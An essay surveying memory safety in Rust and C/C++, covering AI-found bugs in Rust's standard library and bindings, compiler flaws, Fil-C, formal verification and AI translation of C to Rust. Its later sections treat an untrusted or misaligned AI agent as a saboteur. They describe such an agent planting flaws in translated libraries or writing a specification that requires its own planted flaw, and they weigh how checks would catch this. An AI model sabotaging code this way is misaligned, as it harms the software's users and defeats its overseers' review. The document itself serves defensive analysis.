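Forbidding unsafe code does little to stop an author who doesn't need a memory error. A contributor to a Rust developers' forum points out in *Regarding forbidding unsafe* that Rust treats starting another program or linking to foreign code as safe. The contributor argues that ruling out everything a malicious author might do would require a much broader concept of unsafe code and mean giving up many of the language's features. Attackers needed no memory error in August 2026 when, according to *Атака на пакет arrayref Rust* (2026), they hijacked the popular Rust package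 arrayref so that building it downloaded malware.

### Memory errors in Rust's standard library

Code without unsafe blocks still calls libraries that contain them. Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI system called Hyenas to look for bugs in Rust's standard library, which almost every Rust program depends on. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports several memory-safety errors, some of which a program could trigger without any unsafe code of its own.

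Bae traces them to three kinds of misplaced trust in the library's unsafe code:

- It assumed that a piece of code would not panic. A panic at the wrong moment can leave data half updated.
- It assumed that code supplied by the library's user would behave correctly.
- It assumed that the underlying system would behave as expected.

Rust developers know the first two kinds but still find them hard to avoid. Bae considers the third newly within reach of AI tools. Rudra, an earlier tool by Bae and colleagues, analysed 43,000 Rust packages and found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs, two of them in the standard library, according to Georgia Tech.

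Bae nevertheless argues that Rust's safety model sets a standard that is hard to meet but worth keeping. Ownership and the type system rule out whole classes of memory errors, and these findings are notable because safe Rust code isn't supposed to be able to cause undefined behaviour. A C library function that corrupts memory when a caller misuses it may be working as documented, but if the caller wrote only safe Rust, the library is at fault and its developers have to fix it.

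In *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, Kobzol (2026) warns for a similar reason against comparing vulnerability counts between the languages. Rust developers may report a library flaw that no existing program triggers. In *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, Zhang (2026) reports that the same lab got very different results on the Linux kernel, which is mostly C. The lab's 59 reports led to 33 CVE entries, and it built eight exploits that gave a local user full administrator rights.

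### Where Rust meets C and C++

Many Rust packages are bindings, which wrap a C or C++ library in functions that Rust programs can call safely. Whoever writes a binding has to express the library's rules in Rust's types, including rules that the library's developers never wrote down. Momeu and Sen studied what happens when binding writers express these rules incorrectly.

One example is ssh2, a Rust binding to a C library for secure remote connections. One of its functions returns text that the C library keeps in its own memory. The library releases that memory the next time a program calls the function, but the binding doesn't declare this, so the Rust compiler accepts a program that calls the function twice and then prints the first result, whose memory has already been released. Returning a copy of the text would fix the mistake.

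Momeu and Sen ran AI agents on 16 bindings and three packages that use them. They found 213 bugs that cause undefined behaviour, and a program could reach 191 of them (90%) without unsafe code.

| Cause | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unchecked or invalid value passed between the two sides | 65 |
| Reference to memory that the other side has released or reused | 56 |
| Data shared between threads without protection | 24 |
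| Access that breaks Rust's rules on shared references | 16 |
| Foreign code calling back into Rust at the wrong time | 11 |
| Number that overflows or changes when converted | 11 |
| Other causes | 30 |

The 16 bugs that break the rules on shared references don't corrupt memory with current compilers. Most of the others appear only when a program uses the binding in an unusual way, and Momeu and Sen stress that such flaws aren't necessarily exploitable. They checked the three packages that use the bindings and found five cases where a package's own code reached a flaw in a binding. In one of these cases, a malicious input file could cause an out-of-bounds read.

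The agents also examined the Rust code that connects drivers to the C parts of the Linux kernel. They found 11 more bugs in under two hours, but did not show that an ordinary program could reach any of them.

An earlier project, *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries*, found 46 instances of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 libraries. It ran the libraries' existing tests, which mostly use a library as its developers intended. Momeu and Sen's agents wrote new programs designed to break the rules, which is probably much of the reason they found more. The median audit cost $42. Maintainers had fixed 24 of the 78 findings reported to them and rejected none.

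An agent could use these bindings to cause a memory error without writing an unsafe block, so a rule that forbids unsafe code would not prevent it. But the tools that catch memory errors in C still work here. AddressSanitizer confirmed 107 of the 213 bugs, though this required the researchers to build the C library with it too.

### Flaws in the Rust compiler

The compiler can also accept code it should reject. In October 2026 someone reported an 11-year-old flaw in Rust's borrow checker that let safe code read freed memory. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) reports that the Rust project gave the flaw high priority but said that exploiting it required deliberately malicious code.

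If that assessment is right and honest authors practically never write code that depends on the flaw, such code is strong evidence of sabotage rather than a mistake. Once the project fixes the compiler, the new version should also reject any such code already in a repository, so the flaw would be a poor way to hide sabotage meant to last.

A second compiler flaw came to light in December, when Anthropic published *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), a test of four ways to find logic flaws with AI models. The simplest methods worked best. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, identifies these as reading the code for flaws and trying to prove informally that it is correct. Attempts to prove that safe Rust is safe produced dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that read memory after it had been released. The borrow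 checker's mistake was a logic flaw, and the model had to reason about what the compiler should accept.

### Safer ways to keep C and C++

Programmers can also prevent memory errors without rewriting a program in a new language. A dialect such as Checked C lets them add bounds annotations to the source code, so the compiler can insert the checks that ordinary C lacks. A hardened C++ library checks each index into its own lists and arrays, and stops the program if the index is out of range. These methods protect only code that uses the annotations or the library's types, so a raw pointer elsewhere in the program stays unprotected.

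Fil-C goes further. In *Memory Safety Absolutists*, Sarnacki (2026) explains that this compiler turns C and C++ code into programs that panic on an out-of-bounds access or a use after free. It tracks which memory each pointer may access and uses a garbage collector, which releases memory only when nothing refers to it. Fil-C gives practical support to Svoboda's point that a C compiler is free to add every check Rust has.

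Fil-C's creator has called Rust memory-unsafe because unsafe blocks can bypass its guarantees. The designer of Zig, which leaves memory safety to the programmer, has made a similar argument and is planning a mode inspired by Fil-C. Sarnacki finds much of this criticism disingenuous, though he hopes Fil-C succeeds. The criticism is valid for sabotage, because an overflow planted in an unsafe Rust block can corrupt memory, while a program built with Fil-C would stop at the same overflow.

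Rust rejects many memory errors at compile time, while Fil-C lets the faulty program run until it reaches the bad access. Fil-C's checks and garbage collector also use time and memory that some C programs can't spare. The protection applies only to people who run the Fil-C build, so a planted overflow still works against anyone who installs an ordinary build of the same source.

### Proving that a program is correct

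Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. It used to require years of expert work, but AI models have greatly reduced the effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs by Claude about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

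The proofs start from the small programs that fuzzers use to test a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions for all inputs under 64 megabytes. They therefore cover even rare values that a fuzzer never tries. But they apply only to the chosen entry points, on a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux.

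If such proofs become routine, C's lack of memory safety may stop mattering much. A programmer can write provably safe C by proving that each pointer is valid wherever it is used. For someone who already plans to prove everything else about a large program, this would be modest extra work, particularly if tools handle the simple cases. On this view, a memory-safe language saves some effort but makes little difference to the final assurance.

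A proof of correct behaviour can rule out attacks that nobody listed. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* gives the example of an internet service that adds positive numbers. Suppose its specification requires only that every answer be positive. An attacker who could inject code could make the service return zero, so a valid proof also rules out code injection.

The same example shows how little a proof may cover. A service that answered "5" to every request would also satisfy the specification. A saboteur working in C or Rust could make the service give some customers the wrong total without invalidating the proof. The essay acknowledges that proofs protect people only if the specification excludes the bad behaviour, and that the people who write the specification can overlook something, such as secrets that leak through a program's response times.

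In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 had recently produced 16 bug fixes by formalising one of Anthropic's own software packages. But their main point is that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct, and that the hard part is now choosing the specification and the model of the system.

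Code outside the proof can fail as well. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and finding a buffer overflow in the runtime software beneath it. The proof covered the library but not the runtime. Category Labs, which is verifying parts of a blockchain in C++, reports that a proof about the code itself exposed undefined behaviour that an ordinary review by Claude had missed. It also reports that a proof about a simplified model can miss a bug when the code departs from the model.

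Proofs are useful for work by an untrusted agent because nobody has to trust the agent that writes them. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step. People have to trust only about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules.

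One person reading 200 lines an hour could read those 26,000 lines in about 130 hours. A proper review would take longer because the lines are denser than ordinary code, but it is feasible. A different agent, guided by people, wrote the specifications. That separation is essential because an agent that wrote both the code and the specification could plant a flaw in the code and write the specification to require it.

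### Translating old code with AI

AI could also replace old C and C++ code. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes a non-profit organisation that would use AI to rewrite widely used open-source libraries in Rust, with a target of 100 million lines before 2030 for about $100 million. DARPA's Translating All C to Rust (TRACTOR) programme already funds research on such translation, using both AI and older methods. Companies are also using AI to rewrite C code. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite of giflib, a C image library.

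IFP estimates savings of about $2 billion. It assumes that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities and that each exploited one costs $4.8 million. A vulnerability then costs $27,000 on average, so saving $2 billion means removing about 74,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, or 740 per million lines of code. That rate is close to Google's figure for C and C++ in Android, but Google's figure may describe only Android's riskiest components. The real savings could be several times smaller and still exceed the cost.

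Translation doesn't remove logic flaws and can add new ones. The Rust consultancy corrode discusses an audit of Rust versions of the basic Unix tools for copying, moving and deleting files. The largest group of flaws came from programs that checked a file's path and then used the path again, when an attacker could have redirected it in between. The usual fix is to open the file once and keep using the open file. Because of these flaws, Ubuntu 26.04 kept the older C versions of three tools. *Does Safe == Secure?* also finds vulnerabilities in safe Rust caused by misused libraries and configurations, with a rise in denial-of-service and cryptographic failures.

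An agent that translates a whole library can change any line of it, and people can't read the result as fast as the agent writes it. IFP says human review has already become the main bottleneck. If a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour for 1,500 hours a year, 100 million lines would take about 333 years of work, or 67 people for five years. IFP's budget would pay for a team of "tens" of people, including researchers and administrators. IFP's plan relies on automated checks that the new code matches the old, with expert review as a final layer.

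IFP's list of risks includes unreliable AI and tests that fail to establish that the translated code is equivalent to the original, but not a model that plants flaws on purpose. IFP recommends that federal purchasing rules favour memory-safe software, which would increase demand for translated code without setting a standard for how far to trust the translator.

Reviewers can compare a translation with the old program, much as Lily does when it searches for backdoors, but new code gives them no earlier version to check against. Momeu and Sen's agents found 23 places where a binding behaved differently from the library or system beneath it, without signs of malice. Honest translators will make such mistakes too, but a team can correct them without knowing the motive. The comparison works best when an agent translates one component at a time and keeps its design. IFP wants AI to improve the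 architecture during translation, which would make the code easier to maintain but harder to compare with the original.

Leaving the C code in place is risky as well. Suppose a million lines of it contain 100 undiscovered memory-safety vulnerabilities, a cautious figure for Android-like code, and attackers eventually exploit one in 431, the recent rate for all disclosed flaws. The expected number of exploited vulnerabilities is then about 0.23. Suppose also that a planted flaw would certainly lead to one equally harmful attack. Having the agent translate the code would then do more harm than good only if it had more than a 23% chance of getting a flaw past the checks somewhere in those million lines. Memory errors are probably exploited more often than the average flaw, which would raise that threshold, but AI tools are now finding many of the old errors anyway, which lowers it.

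For most projects, the published evidence on how rarely models misbehave unprompted puts the risk well below that threshold. But in a programme covering 100 million lines, a misaligned model that translated a hundred libraries could leave a flaw in each, and somebody who knew about the flaws could exploit them all at once. Accidental errors are mostly unrelated across libraries, and attackers discover them one at a time. Dividing the libraries among models from different developers, and having a second model compare each translation with the original C, would make such a coordinated attack less likely.
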